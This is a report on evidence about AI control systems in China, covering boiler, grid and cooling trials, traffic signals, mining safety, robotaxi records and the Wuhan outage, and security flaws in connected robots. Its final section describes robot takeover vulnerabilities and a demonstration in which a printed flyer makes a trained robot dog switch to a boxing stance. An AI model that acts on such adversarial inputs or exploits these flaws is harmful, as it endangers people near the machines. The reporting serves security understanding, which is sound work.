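The formal goal was to maximise the expected reward R(π) while keeping expected penalties within a limit, C(π) ≤ l. Better combustion efficiency made up 80 per cent of the reward, and lower nitrogen oxide emissions made up the rest. The penalties covered breaches of limits on pressure, temperature and power output. Because C is an expected total, a policy can satisfy the condition and still breach one of these limits at a particular moment, and the operator's judgement was one safeguard against such breaches.

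In six tests at two of the plants, combustion efficiency rose by 0.31 to 0.65 percentage points. The researchers estimated that a gain of half a point at a 600-megawatt unit would save more than 4,000 tonnes of coal a year. That saving would be worthwhile if the gain lasted, but each test took only one to two hours. The figures also compare the starting efficiency with the best later reading. Efficiency can drift by itself within an hour, so this comparison would often show a gain even if the AI had no effect.

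Some other measurements suggest a real improvement. In one test, unburnt carbon in the ash fell from 0.56 to 0.38 per cent. But the operators knew they were in a test and may have paid more attention than usual. The team could have measured this effect by running similar tests without the recommendations.

A paper can report that a system was deployed without showing that it worked in the field. *On Training Effective Reinforcement Learning Agents for Real-time Power Grid Operation* reports that engineers installed a prototype voltage controller in State Grid's provincial control centre in Jiangsu, where it exchanged data with the grid's management system every five minutes. But the paper's evidence that the controller works comes from numerical studies of grid snapshots, which test whether an action would have solved a problem in a simulator. These studies can't show whether dispatchers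 carried out the action, or what happened on the real network if they did.

*Rethink AI-based Power Grid Control* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2020) gave more detailed results. The researchers collected 10,433 snapshots of the Jiangsu grid from January to March 2020 and treated each as a case with a voltage or power line outside its limits. They trained two controllers on 9,433 snapshots and tested them on the other 1,000. The controller trained by reinforcement learning fixed 978 test cases in a single step. The other, which used imitation learning to copy actions that had already worked in the simulator, fixed 979.

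The researchers concluded that imitation learning performed better, but a difference of one case in 1,000 is negligible. The main advantage of imitation learning was that it needed much less training. Both controllers also failed to solve some cases that had a solution. Random changes to the settings eventually fixed 987 of the test cases, after about 12 attempts on average. An operator could not make 12 random changes to a live grid, but could send the cases the AI fails to solve to a slower conventional program or to a dispatcher.

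The team split the snapshots at random, which may also have made the test too easy, because snapshots taken a few minutes apart can be almost identical. If one went into the training set and its neighbour into the test set, the controller was tested on a case it had in effect already seen. Training on January and February and testing on March would have been harder, and testing on the summer peak harder still.

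| System | Who acts | Test | Compared with | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre cooling | The software | Over 2,000 hours in working server rooms | PID control in other periods | 14–21 per cent less energy for the rooms' cooling units |
| DeepThermal | The boiler operator | Six published tests of one to two hours | The value at the start of each test | Efficiency up by at most 0.31–0.65 percentage points |
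| Jiangsu voltage control | The software, in a simulator | 1,000 grid snapshots | Random changes and another AI method | About 98 per cent of cases fixed in one step |

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers*, published in September 2026, found that machine-learning methods for cooling had advanced faster than the evidence from their deployment. It also found that researchers rarely connect a prediction's accuracy to the energy it saves. A model can predict temperatures extremely well and still save no energy if the operator already runs the fans at sensible speeds.

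Trials outside China have produced roughly similar savings. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo et al., 2022) reports live experiments by Google and DeepMind at two commercial sites, which saved about 9 and 13 per cent of energy. This makes the Chinese result more believable, because another team, using a different system, also found that learned control could save energy in live use. The percentages do not show that the Chinese controller is better, because the baselines and equipment were different.

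### Adaptive traffic lights and "city brains"

Closed-loop AI is most common where operators can keep the public out. Traffic lights are an exception, since software can change their timing from minute to minute while drivers and pedestrians are using the road.

A traffic signal repeats a cycle of greens and reds. Engineers can change the cycle length, the order in which traffic movements get a green, each movement's share of the green time, and the delay between greens at neighbouring junctions, according to *A Novel Decentralized Game-Theoretic Adaptive Traffic Signal Controller*. In a fixed-time system, they set these in advance from past traffic counts. An actuated signal reacts to vehicle sensors, for example by extending a green while cars are arriving. An adaptive system keeps recalculating the timings from current traffic, often for several junctions together.

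Suppose the traffic lights at a junction have a 90-second cycle with 80 seconds of green, shared equally between two roads. On the main road, one car passes every two seconds, so 20 get through in each 40-second green. If 22.5 cars arrive per cycle, the queue grows by 100 cars in an hour. An adaptive system could give the main road 50 seconds, enough for 25 cars, and the side road 30. This works if the side road is quiet, but if both roads are full, there is no spare green time to move.

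Coordination between junctions can help even then. A car travelling at 50 kilometres an hour takes 36 seconds to cover 500 metres, so if the next light is 500 metres away, it should turn green about 36 seconds after the first. Software that adjusts only one junction may just move the queue to the next one faster.

Some Chinese cities include adaptive signals in a larger platform known as a "city brain", a name popularised by Alibaba's Hangzhou project, which began in 2016. These platforms can combine data from cameras, road sensors and navigation apps, and may forecast queues, alert the police to a crash, or give an ambulance a series of green lights. A city that reports having a "city brain" may use it for advisory functions such as crash alerts, closed-loop functions such as automatic signal timing, or both.

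If the AI can choose signal timings only within set safety limits, a bad choice will usually cause a traffic jam rather than a collision. Signal controllers normally have a separate check that stops conflicting directions from getting a green light together, and engineers set minimum times for pedestrians to cross. A fault in the central platform could still disrupt many junctions at once, so each signal needs a local timing plan to fall back on.

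The broadest estimate of the benefits comes from a 2025 study in *Nature Communications* of China's 100 most congested cities. Its simulations suggested that adaptive signals could cut trip times by 8 to 11 per cent and carbon dioxide emissions by more than 31 million tonnes, according to Electropages' *How Big Data Could Reduce Traffic Carbon Emissions* (2025). The figures for all 100 cities are extrapolations, while the best result observed in pilot cities was a 15 per cent reduction in trip delays.

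A 15 per cent cut in delay is also smaller than a 15 per cent cut in travel time. If a 30-minute trip includes 10 minutes of delay, the driver saves a minute and a half, or 5 per cent of the trip. The emissions estimate of 31 million tonnes is about 3 per cent of China's transport emissions in 2021, which Electropages gives as 996 million tonnes.

Real savings could be larger or smaller than simulated ones. Cities with poorly timed signals have more to gain than those that have already tuned them well. Faster roads may also attract people who previously took the metro or drove at another time, and a simulation with a fixed number of trips would not include this effect. Officials could test a system by switching between adaptive and fixed timing on randomly chosen days. Those tests should record collisions and pedestrian waiting times as well as car speeds.

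### Accident totals in coal mining

The trials of cooling, boilers and voltage control did not measure injuries. Serious accidents are too rare for a trial in one building or power station to show much about injuries, so researchers need records from many workplaces over several years.

Coal mining deaths in China fell from nearly 7,000 in 2002 to just over 300 in 2019, according to official totals. AI can't explain much of this fall, because the central government's main push for "intelligent" coal mines began in 2020. Stricter enforcement, better control of gas, ordinary mechanisation and the closure of thousands of small mines are much more likely causes. Newer systems may have saved lives since then, but the national total can't show how many.

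Closing dangerous mines lowers the death rate even if no remaining mine becomes safer. Suppose small and large mines each employ 10,000 people, and 20 workers die each year in the small mines and five in the large ones. The overall rate is 12.5 deaths per 10,000 workers. If the government closes all the small mines, the rate falls to five, a drop of 60 per cent. If the large mines installed remote-controlled machinery in the same year and it had no effect on safety, someone looking only at the overall rate might attribute the whole drop to the machinery.

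Chinese officials often report coal deaths per million tonnes, a rate that can fall just because each miner produces more. Suppose a mine with 1,000 workers produces a million tonnes a year and averages one death a year. It then automates, halves its workforce and doubles its output. If each worker faces the same danger as before, the mine will average one death every two years, and its deaths per million tonnes will fall by 75 per cent. Halving annual deaths is a real benefit, but it comes entirely from sending fewer people underground, and the risk to each remaining worker doesn't change.

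Under-reporting can make a safety system look better or worse than it is. A manager whose promotion depends on a good safety record has a reason to hide injuries, so a fall in reported injuries may partly reflect pressure to meet a target. Cameras and digital records make accidents harder to hide, so a mine that installs them may report more accidents even as it becomes safer. Deaths are harder to hide than broken fingers, and researchers can check employers' reports against hospital or insurance records.

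### Separating the effect of automation from everything else

Comparing automated mines with other mines would probably exaggerate the safety benefit of automation. Large, well-funded companies can afford new machinery sooner, and they also tend to have better ventilation, training and management, so their mines would tend to look safer even if the automation had no effect.

Researchers can reduce this problem by comparing changes over time in a group that adopts a system and a similar group that has not yet done so. State Grid Jiaxing could evaluate its dispatching assistant this way. The method, known as difference-in-differences, can work even if the two groups start at different levels. Suppose injuries fall from 10 to 6 per 1,000 workers in mines that automate, and from 14 to 12 in similar mines that have not yet automated. The estimated effect is the difference between the two declines,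 four minus two, or a reduction of two injuries per 1,000 workers.

The estimate is reliable only if injury rates in both groups would have changed by the same amount without automation. Researchers should check whether the two rates moved together in earlier years. They also need to know why a mine automated when it did. If managers bought the equipment after an unusually bad year, injuries would probably have fallen the next year anyway. If a company introduced new training at the same time, researchers can't use these figures to separate the effect of the training from that of the machines.

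Economists often estimate how factory robots affect injuries by comparing places with different industries. A city with many car workers in 2005, for example, was likely to gain more robots in later years than a city with many garment workers, because carmakers everywhere bought more of them. Economists multiply each industry's national growth in robots by its earlier share of local jobs, then compare the resulting measure of exposure to robots with changes in injuries. Some studies use robot growth in other countries instead, because a boom in Chinese car sales could increase both robot purchases and accidents.

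This approach also has weaknesses. Cities that make cars may differ from cities that make garments in wages, exports or the strictness of inspections, and any of these could affect injuries. Robots may also shift danger elsewhere. If a factory automates welding and its former welders become delivery riders, factory injuries will fall but road injuries may rise. Injuries to contractors who repair the robots may appear in another company's records. A study that follows workers would detect these effects better than one that follows factories.

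Robots can remove some hazards and add others. A robot that lifts heavy parts can prevent back injuries, but it can also crush a technician who enters its cage during a repair. A faster production line may give the remaining workers more strain injuries. The overall effect depends on what the robot does and how the company organises the work around it, so researchers should report different kinds of injury separately.

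Even a large effect on deaths is hard to detect quickly. Suppose 100 automated mines and 100 comparable mines each employ 1,000 people, and the normal rate is one death per 10,000 workers a year. If automation halves the risk, the automated mines should average five deaths a year and the others ten. Chance alone could easily produce that gap in a single year. After four years the expected totals would be 20 and 40, and chance would rarely produce a gap that large. A study could get an answer sooner by also counting serious injuries, which are more common, if mines report them consistently.

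## Automated vehicles on public roads: operating records and incidents

Robotaxis are the most visible closed-loop AI in China, and they share the road with people who have not agreed to take part in a trial. A robotaxi is a taxi driven by a Level 4 system, which needs no human driver within set conditions, such as a mapped district in ordinary weather. Some carry a safety driver who can take over, while others have nobody in the front seats. The largest operators include Pony AI, WeRide and Baidu, which runs the Apollo Go service.

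### Fleets, cities and rides

Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide publish different measures of their size, so nobody can rank them from their own figures. The table uses the autumn results in Baidu (2026), Pony AI's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026) and WeRide's *内幕消息 截至2026年9月30日止第三季度的未经审计财务业绩* (2026).

| Company | Robotaxis | Cities | Use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baidu (Apollo Go) | No total in the November results | 30 worldwide | 34 million km from July to September 2026 |
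| Pony AI | 2,768 (30 September 2026) | Target of 20 worldwide by the end of 2026 | Fare revenue up nearly 400 per cent in a year |
| WeRide | Over 2,300 (31 October 2026) | Guangzhou, Abu Dhabi and Dubai, among others | 21 orders per car per day in China |

Fleet size is a poor measure of activity because a car parked in a depot counts as much as a busy one. A thousand cars that each take 21 orders a day make 21,000 trips, while two thousand that each take five make 10,000. The busier fleet has more chances to crash, so distance driven is the most useful figure for assessing safety.

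These totals also include cars outside China. About 600 of WeRide's robotaxis are in the Middle East, and more than 90 per cent of its robotaxi revenue comes from abroad. Pony AI plans to reach 3,500 cars worldwide by the end of 2026. In China, it has merged two service areas in Guangzhou into one of more than 1,000 square kilometres, and it has started work in Hangzhou, Chongqing and Hengqin.

Baidu used to publish the number of rides provided by Apollo Go, its robotaxi service. It reported 3.4 million fully driverless rides in the last quarter of 2025 and 3.2 million in the first quarter of 2026. Weekly rides in the first quarter averaged about 250,000 and peaked at over 350,000 in March. By April, Apollo Go had provided more than 22 million rides in total, including those with a safety driver.

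Baidu gave no ride total in the robotaxi sections of its August and November results, which covered the first two full quarters after a fleet-wide failure in Wuhan. Investors and the public therefore can't tell from ride numbers how much business its robotaxi service, Apollo Go, lost. Baidu reported that fully driverless rides in Shenzhen had risen by about 170 per cent in a quarter, but didn't give the starting number.

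Carmakers are also entering the market. In October 2026 Xpeng announced that it had received a licence to carry paying passengers in Guangzhou, according to China Economic Review's *China grants driverless car permits to VW and Xpeng* (2026). The licence covers "demonstration operations", widely seen as the last major test before full commercial approval. Global Times reported that Xpeng has since started passenger rides with nobody in the driver's seat. Its chief executive called this a step "toward fully driverless operations", which suggests the company does not yet regard the service as fully driverless.

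Level 3 cars, whose drivers must take over on request, have driven far less than robotaxis. A fleet of Arcfox cars from the state-owned carmaker BAIC had driven just over 150,000 kilometres by mid-October. Apollo Go's fleet averaged about that distance every ten hours in the third quarter.

### Delivery vans and other driverless vehicles

Driverless delivery vans get less attention than robotaxis, although they use many of the same streets. A typical van is small and electric, with no cab. Depot staff load it with parcels, and it follows a mapped route to a neighbourhood collection point, where a courier unloads it and takes the parcels to people's doors. This saves the courier repeated drives between the depot and the neighbourhood. Chinese makers of these vans include Neolix and Zelos.

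A van without passengers is easier to make safe in some ways. It can brake as hard as its tyres allow without throwing anyone forward, and most models are slow and fairly light. A vehicle's kinetic energy depends on its mass and the square of its speed, so a one-tonne van at 30 kilometres an hour carries an eighth of the energy of a two-tonne car at 60. But the van often drives close to the kerb, among cyclists and scooters, and even a slow van can kill someone by running over them. It can also block a cycle lane when it stops, and nobody is on board to move it.

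Totals for "autonomous vehicles" often combine robotaxis with other driverless vehicles. Of WeRide's roughly 4,100 Level 4 vehicles, about 1,800 are minibuses, street sweepers and other vehicles that aren't robotaxis. Pony AI has begun producing a driverless light truck and is preparing the first deployments with logistics companies in China's largest cities. Beijing's demonstration zone covers eight uses, including deliveries, mobile shops, patrols and road sweeping, according to Global Times (2026).

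### What a robotaxi depends on

A computer in the car does the driving. It combines sensor data, predicts what nearby road users will do, and chooses a speed and steering angle many times a second. It has to be in the car because a mobile connection can slow down or drop at any moment. But a robotaxi service also relies on several things outside the car.

A cloud service matches passengers with cars, sets destinations, monitors each vehicle and distributes software updates. If a car loses contact with the service, it may still be able to drive safely, but nobody can monitor it or send it help. Engineers must decide how long a car may keep driving without contact. A car with a two-second limit will stop in every tunnel with poor reception, while one with a ten-minute limit could drive dangerously for ten minutes without anyone at the company knowing.

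Robotaxis commonly use detailed maps of lanes, kerbs and traffic lights, so the car can prepare for a junction before its sensors detect it. The map can be wrong if a road crew moved the lanes overnight, and the car must then give priority to its sensors. Many cars also receive correction signals that improve the accuracy of satellite positioning from a few metres to a few centimetres. Without these signals, a car can still find its position by comparing its surroundings with the map, but it has less margin for error.

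Remote staff deal with situations the software can't resolve. For example, a parked lorry may block the lane so that the car can only pass by crossing a solid line. The car sends pictures to a control centre, a worker approves a path, and the car drives it while still monitoring traffic itself. Steering the car directly from the control centre is riskier because of the delay. At 36 kilometres an hour, a car travels 10 metres a second, so with a delay of 0.3 seconds it has moved 3 metres by the time the worker sees the image, and it moves further while she reacts.

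An automated car connects to remote workers through the mobile network and usually through the operator's cloud service. If either fails, the car loses both its normal instructions and access to the workers who could help it recover.

### The Wuhan outage of 31 March 2026

Police in Wuhan began receiving calls about Apollo Go cars blocking roads at 8:57 p.m. on Tuesday 31 March, according to Caixin's *Baidu’s Apollo Go Robotaxis Suffer Mass Malfunction on Wuhan Roads* (2026). They sent traffic and transport officers to the scene, along with Apollo Go staff. A traffic police officer later said in a video that at least 100 cars had stopped, according to Reuters' *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan caused by 'system failure', police say* (2026).

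In *Baidu robotaxi outage in Wuhan exposes system fragility at scale*, Wang (2026) interviewed Lu Guanggu, a passenger whose robotaxi stopped abruptly on an elevated section of the city's Third Ring Road during the outage. The app still showed his trip as active, and customer service didn't answer his repeated calls. About half an hour later, an automated voice in the car blamed a "network issue". The car left the main carriageway only after its emergency call system responded. The trip, which normally takes about 20 minutes, took nearly two hours.

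Lu could have opened the doors, but he stayed in the car because traffic was passing close by. Other passengers also stayed inside and called the police. Local media reported that some spent nearly two hours in the stopped cars. Apollo Go offered Lu a free ride, in effect refunding the failed one, and two vouchers worth 20 yuan each.

Early on Wednesday, police attributed the outage to a suspected system failure and said nobody was injured. Videos online appeared to show other vehicles hitting stopped robotaxis from behind, so the lack of injuries was probably partly luck. A driver rounding a bend on an elevated road at 80 kilometres an hour covers more than 20 metres every second and doesn't expect a taxi to be stopped in the lane.

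"System failure" can describe almost any fault that stops many cars at once. Zhu Xichan, a professor at Tongji University in Shanghai, told Wang that the cars had more likely lost communication with Baidu's servers than suffered a fault in their driving software. The message about a network issue fits this explanation. Passengers could still phone the police, so a complete failure of the city's mobile networks is unlikely. But Zhu was commenting as an outside expert, and faulty servers, a failed connection or a bad software update could all have caused what passengers saw.

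### The permit freeze

In late April, Semafor's *China slows robotaxi rollout after system failure* (2026) reported that the central government had responded by suspending new robotaxi licences, ordering a review and stopping companies from adding cars to their fleets. Baidu's shares fell 3.9 per cent, and its rivals' shares fell less. *China stopped issuing new robotaxi licenses over a glitch* (Gioino, 2026), citing Bloomberg, reported that the freeze also blocked new tests and expansion into more cities.

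In July, Bloomberg's unnamed sources said that the review had ended in late June and that some cities were gradually issuing permits again, according to The Star's *China resumes issuing robotaxi licenses after long freeze*. One of the first permits went to the driving software company Momenta for trials in Shenzhen. In Wuhan, where the review had taken hundreds of robotaxis off the streets, residents had been posting videos of Apollo Go cars, some with safety drivers, since early July.

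Evidence for the start of the freeze and the end of the review therefore comes largely from anonymous sources. MIIT, which oversees the sector, did not answer Bloomberg's questions. The evidence that growth resumed is firmer because it comes from named companies. Xpeng announced its Guangzhou licence in October. WeRide's robotaxi fleet grew by roughly 475 cars, or 26 per cent, in its latest quarter, and the Middle East accounted for only about 200 of them.

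Neither the government nor Baidu had disclosed details of the cause by Bloomberg's July report. In both its August and November results, Baidu credited Apollo Go with "an outstanding safety record" but did not mention the outage in the robotaxi sections.

Regulators may well have told the other operators privately what went wrong, and a good review could have led to a fix without a public report. But passengers, city officials and outside engineers have no way to check. Neither do foreign regulators, although Apollo Go now carries passengers in Dubai and is testing in London. Aviation authorities publish accident reports partly so that airlines in other countries can correct the same fault before it causes another accident.

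### When a hundred cars stop at once

Like a driverless mining truck, a robotaxi usually stops when it can't continue safely (its minimal-risk response). This is sensible for one car on a quiet street. But in a common-cause failure in Wuhan, at least 100 robotaxis stopped on the same evening, some of them on fast roads, and the stopped cars became a hazard.

The number of cars matters because they all rely on the same small team of remote workers. If a city has 1,000 robotaxis and each gets stuck once every 1,000 hours, for unrelated reasons, one car gets stuck each hour on average. If a remote worker needs six minutes to get a car moving again, a team of ten has very little to do. But if a shared fault stops 100 cars at once, the same team needs an hour to get them all moving, even if its own screens and connections still work.

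A company can't detect the risk of a server fault stopping its entire fleet by studying how often single cars fail, even if those figures have been excellent for years. If cars failed independently in this example, the chance of 100 being stuck at the same moment would be practically zero. The company has to test the whole service, for example by cutting the connection to a few dozen cars on a closed road and timing how long staff take to clear them.

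San Francisco had a similar failure in December 2025, when a power cut knocked out traffic lights and robotaxis from the American company Waymo blocked roads and emergency vehicles. Waymo said that its cars can treat a dead traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes ask remote staff to confirm, and that these requests piled up. Gioino put the fleet at 800 to 1,000 cars. Mary Ellen Carroll, the head of the city's emergency management department, complained that police and rescue workers had to move the cars themselves and were becoming "default roadside assistance". Waymo has since updated its software.

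If a car's cameras or main computer have failed, changing lanes could be more dangerous than stopping in its lane with the hazard lights on. But if only the connection to the server has failed, the car can still detect the road. Zhu Xichan said that affected cars should ideally pull over to the roadside instead of stopping in traffic. An elevated road may have no hard shoulder, so the car would have to continue to the next exit without supervision.

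Operators can also limit how many cars one fault affects by dividing a fleet among several independent servers, connecting each car to two mobile networks, and installing an update in 20 cars before sending it to 1,000. These measures cost money, and two mobile networks may still share a cable or a power supply. An analyst Wang interviewed wanted companies to reassess backup systems in the cars, on the servers and in the links between them, along with their plans for getting passengers out.

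### Other crashes and failures

In August 2025 an Apollo Go car with a passenger on board fell into a construction pit in Chongqing, and in May a Pony AI car caught fire on a road in Beijing. Reuters mentioned both incidents in its report on Wuhan and said nobody was hurt, but gave no causes. The fall suggests a problem with the car's sensors, its map or the barriers around the site, while the fire may have had nothing to do with automated driving.

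In a more serious crash in December 2025, a robotaxi hit and injured two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, Hunan province. To judge the software's part, investigators need to know when it first detected the pedestrians, when it braked, and whether a safety driver could have intervened. The operator holds most of this data, so the quality of an investigation depends on how much of it the authorities can access.

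The best-documented fatal crash involved driver assistance, not a robotaxi. On 29 March 2025, a Xiaomi SU7 hit a concrete barrier on a motorway in Anhui, and three university students died. According to Xiaomi's published timeline, the car was in navigation-assist mode, a Level 2 function, at 116 kilometres an hour as it approached roadworks. The system detected an obstacle, warned the driver and began slowing the car. The driver took over within about a second, and the car hit the barrier one to three seconds later. Its last recorded speed before impact was 97 kilometres an hour.

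At 116 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 32 metres a second. A driver who takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes hard on a dry road needs about 113 metres to stop, a distance the car would cover in about three and a half seconds at its original speed. The warning may therefore have come too late even for an attentive driver. Xiaomi also recorded a warning several minutes earlier that the driver's hands were off the wheel, which suggests that she may not have been fully attentive. The timeline comes from Xiaomi, which built the system and said it had given the car's data to the police.

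A Level 2 crash like this one doesn't belong in a robotaxi's safety record, because the car relied on a human to notice roadworks. But Level 2 systems affect far more people than robotaxis do, because most new passenger cars in China have Level 2 functions and the three robotaxi companies' fleets are tiny by comparison. The crash also shows why handing control back to a driver is difficult, since she has little to do for long periods and then must give her full attention within two seconds.

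### How much a record without deaths would prove

Global Times reported that more than 1,500 vehicles in Beijing's demonstration zone had logged over 70 million kilometres of "safe testing". It did not define "safe" or state that nobody had died. Even if there had been no deaths, the record would be weak evidence that the vehicles are safer than human drivers, because human drivers rarely kill anyone either.

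As with the server-room temperatures, the upper limit on the death rate at 95 per cent confidence, when no deaths are recorded, is three divided by the length of the record, which here is the distance driven. If deaths happen independently at a constant rate *r* per kilometre, the chance of none in *D* kilometres is e^(−*rD*). That chance falls to 5 per cent when *rD* = ln 20, which is almost exactly 3. For 70 million kilometres, the upper limit is 4.3 deaths per 100 million kilometres.

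The US road safety regulator, NHTSA, estimated 1.20 deaths per 100 million vehicle miles in 2024, or about 0.75 per 100 million kilometres. A fleet with nearly six times that death rate would have about a 5 per cent chance of completing 70 million kilometres without a death. The table shows the same calculation for the longer distances Baidu has reported.

| Record | Distance | Upper limit if nobody had died (deaths per 100 million km) |
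|---|---|---|
| Beijing demonstration zone, all vehicle types | 70 million km | 4.3 |
| Apollo Go, fully driverless, August 2026 | 240 million km | 1.25 |
| Apollo Go, total, October 2026 | 390 million km | 0.77 |

A fleet would need about 400 million kilometres without a death to show that its death rate was below the American one. Apollo Go's total is close to that, but Baidu's results do not give the number of deaths. A single death would raise the upper limit on the rate for 390 million kilometres from 0.77 to about 1.2 deaths per 100 million kilometres. By August, roughly 110 million of Apollo Go's kilometres had involved a safety driver, so they measure how well the software and a human perform together.

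The American rate is also an imperfect standard. It covers motorways and country roads, drunk drivers and old cars, whereas robotaxis mostly drive newer cars on city streets. Chinese streets also have many more electric scooters, whose riders are easily hurt. The best comparison would be with human taxi drivers on the same streets at the same hours, but Chinese officials usually publish road deaths per 10,000 vehicles, which can't be converted to deaths per kilometre without knowing how far those vehicles drove. If the human rate on comparable streets were twice the American average, a fleet would need to drive only about 200 million kilometres without a death to show that its rate was lower.

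When an operator replaces its driving model, the old model's record does not fully apply to the new one. Even if the new model is better on average, it can make mistakes that the old one did not. No total distance could have revealed the weakness in Wuhan, because estimating safety from distance assumes that failures are independent, which is not true when vehicles share a fault.

### What operators disclose

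Comparing rates of less serious crashes would provide an answer much sooner. If human drivers on the same roads had one injury crash per million kilometres, they would have about 34 over the 34 million kilometres Apollo Go drove in the third quarter. If Apollo Go had only 17, chance would be a very unlikely explanation. A single quarter could therefore be enough to show a large safety benefit, if Baidu published the number of injury crashes and a fair human comparison.

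In its August and November results, the company reported the distance its vehicles had driven and claimed an outstanding safety record, but gave no count of crashes, injuries or interventions. The figures come from unaudited internal accounts.

After renewal, insuring each of Pony AI's newest robotaxis cost about 40 per cent as much as insuring a human-driven taxi, down from about 50 per cent in 2025. This is indirect evidence of safety, but it is better than a company's own statements because an insurer sees the claims and loses money if it underestimates the risk.

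But a premium also depends on the distance driven, the level of cover, any fleet discount and how much the insurer wants the business. Suppose a human-driven taxi costs 10,000 yuan a year to insure and drives 400 kilometres a day, while a robotaxi costs 4,000 yuan and drives 200. The robotaxi's insurance would cost 80 per cent as much per kilometre as the taxi's. Pony AI could make its figure far more useful by publishing the distance driven and the number of claims.

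Another common measure is the number of disengagements, which are instances when a safety driver takes over or the software hands back control. California introduced annual disengagement reports in the 2010s, and Baidu, Pony AI and WeRide have all filed them for tests there, so the companies know how to collect this data. The figures are easy to misread because a cautious company that tells its drivers to intervene early reports more disengagements than a reckless one, and a company that tests on empty roads reports very few.

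In a fully driverless car, the nearest equivalent is a request for remote help. Operators could publish how often cars request help, how long they wait and how many end up stopped in a traffic lane. The longest wait would be particularly useful after the Wuhan incident, because an average can hide long waits on a single evening. If cars wait 20 seconds for each of 100,000 requests in a month, and another 100 cars wait an hour and a half, the average rises by only about five seconds.

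Since 2021, the United States has required companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving to NHTSA, which publishes the data. The reports don't include the distance driven, and companies can withhold some details as confidential, but they give outsiders a list of crashes to investigate. The public has had to rely mainly on police statements, passengers' accounts and videos for information about the failures in Wuhan and Chongqing.

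## Security tests and official warnings: weaknesses in connected machines

An intruder who controlled a robotaxi fleet's servers could stop the cars deliberately, with much the same effect as the Wuhan outage. If a fleet has never been attacked, its operating record can't show how well it would resist an attack. Better evidence comes from researchers who take machines apart to look for weaknesses, and from agencies that warn of possible harm.

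### How connection changes exposure

Engineers once had to be inside the plant to change the settings on many factory machines. If a machine sends its data to an AI service elsewhere and receives new settings in return, an intruder can try to use the same connection. Such connections can also improve safety. Chongqing's law on automated vehicles, in force since 1 November 2026, provides for a safety officer to take over a vehicle through a cloud platform, according to *Chinese Automated Driving Standards* (2026), an online guide. The officer can then move a stuck car, but someone who steals the officer's login might be able to move it too.

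In December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the DEF CON hacker conference, published a database of known weaknesses in robots, drones and their AI software. An attacker could exploit 79 per cent of the 1,134 assessed weaknesses over a network or from nearby, and only eight required touching the hardware, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026). The group found confirmed evidence of a fix for half of the 255 weaknesses specific to robots, compared with 90 per cent of those in AI software. Some of the other robot weaknesses may have undocumented fixes.

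Unitree, a robot maker in Hangzhou, bases the software for its robot dogs and humanoids on one codebase, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), an advisory from Spain's national cybersecurity agency. As a result, one flaw affected at least four models.

The same thing can happen across companies. In April 2026 researchers disclosed a severe flaw in LeRobot, a free framework from the American company Hugging Face for training and running robots. The flaw could let an intruder take over the server that sends commands to a robot's joints. In early June the project had written a fix but not yet included it in a stable release, according to Tech Times' *ICRA 2026 Day 2* (2026). LeRobot's technical lead acknowledged that the project had historically put research ahead of security. A Chinese factory that built its robots on LeRobot would have had the same flaw as users in other countries.

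An attacker can sometimes mislead an AI system without breaking into it. At a security conference in Taiwan, researchers from VicOne, which sells robot security, showed a robot dog they had trained to respond to pictures with a heart gesture or a boxing stance. When they put a printed flyer in its view, it switched from the heart to the boxing stance, according to iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊*. Because VicOne trained the model itself, the demonstration doesn't show how many commercial robots have this weakness.

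False measurements are a more serious problem on a power grid. *Technical Report on Resilient and Secure Large-Scale Energy Internet Systems* (Zografopoulos, Largman and colleagues, 2026) lists them among the main threats, along with compromised firmware (the software built into a device) and supply chains. Suppose the voltage at a junction is 3 per cent above nominal, but a falsified reading puts it 3 per cent below. A controller that raises the voltage by 3 per cent to correct this leaves the true value 6 per cent too high, outside the usual 5 per cent band, even though it has worked as designed. Operators can compare the reading with those from neighbouring junctions, which works well unless the attacker has falsified several of them consistently.

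### Tests of Unitree's robots

Unitree sold more than 5,500 humanoids and 18,000 four-legged robots in 2025, according to Reuters' *How U.S. military funding propelled China's robot dogs* (2026). In IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* (2025), Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, the founder of the robot security firm Alias Robotics, said researchers concentrate on the company mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. The number of flaws they have found therefore doesn't prove that Unitree is less careful than its competitors. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported that the Vision 60, an American robot dog used by armed forces, also had a flaw, which let anyone on its internal Wi-Fi steer it without logging in, and that INCIBE knew of no fix.

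In September 2025 Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre disclosed that a person within Bluetooth range could take complete control of four Unitree robot models. They said an infected robot could infect others nearby. Their published demonstration only restarted a robot. They had contacted Unitree in May, but it stopped replying in July, so they made the flaw public. Nine days later Unitree said it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon.

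*Cybersecurity AI* (Mayoral-Vilches, Makris and Finisterre, 2025) reported that the G1 humanoid robot sent data to outside servers every five minutes without notifying its operator. The data included sound, images, the robot's surroundings and the state of its motors, according to *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025). In a factory, such data could reveal the layout and the production process even if the robot always moved correctly.

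Unitree disputed this. According to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics addresses robot security flaw, update imminent*, the company said its robots work offline by default and, once a user authorises a connection, send only basic data such as serial numbers and health status to servers in Singapore or the user's own region. An independent laboratory could settle much of the disagreement by recording what data a G1 sends when its owner has refused authorisation. Despite their criticism, the researchers called the G1's security architecture the most mature they had seen in commercial robotics.

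In August 2026 the researcher Olivier Laflamme disclosed two more ways to gain full control of the computer that moves the G1 EDU, a separate version of the robot. One relied on a Unitree cloud service that failed to check whether an account owned the robot. Paganini's *Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (2026) quotes Laflamme as saying that an intruder could have spied through the cameras or disabled collision detection in a machine weighing about 40 kilograms. The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026) reported that Laflamme demonstrated the spread from robot to robot with only two robots in one room. Whether an infection would spread through a busy warehouse is unknown.

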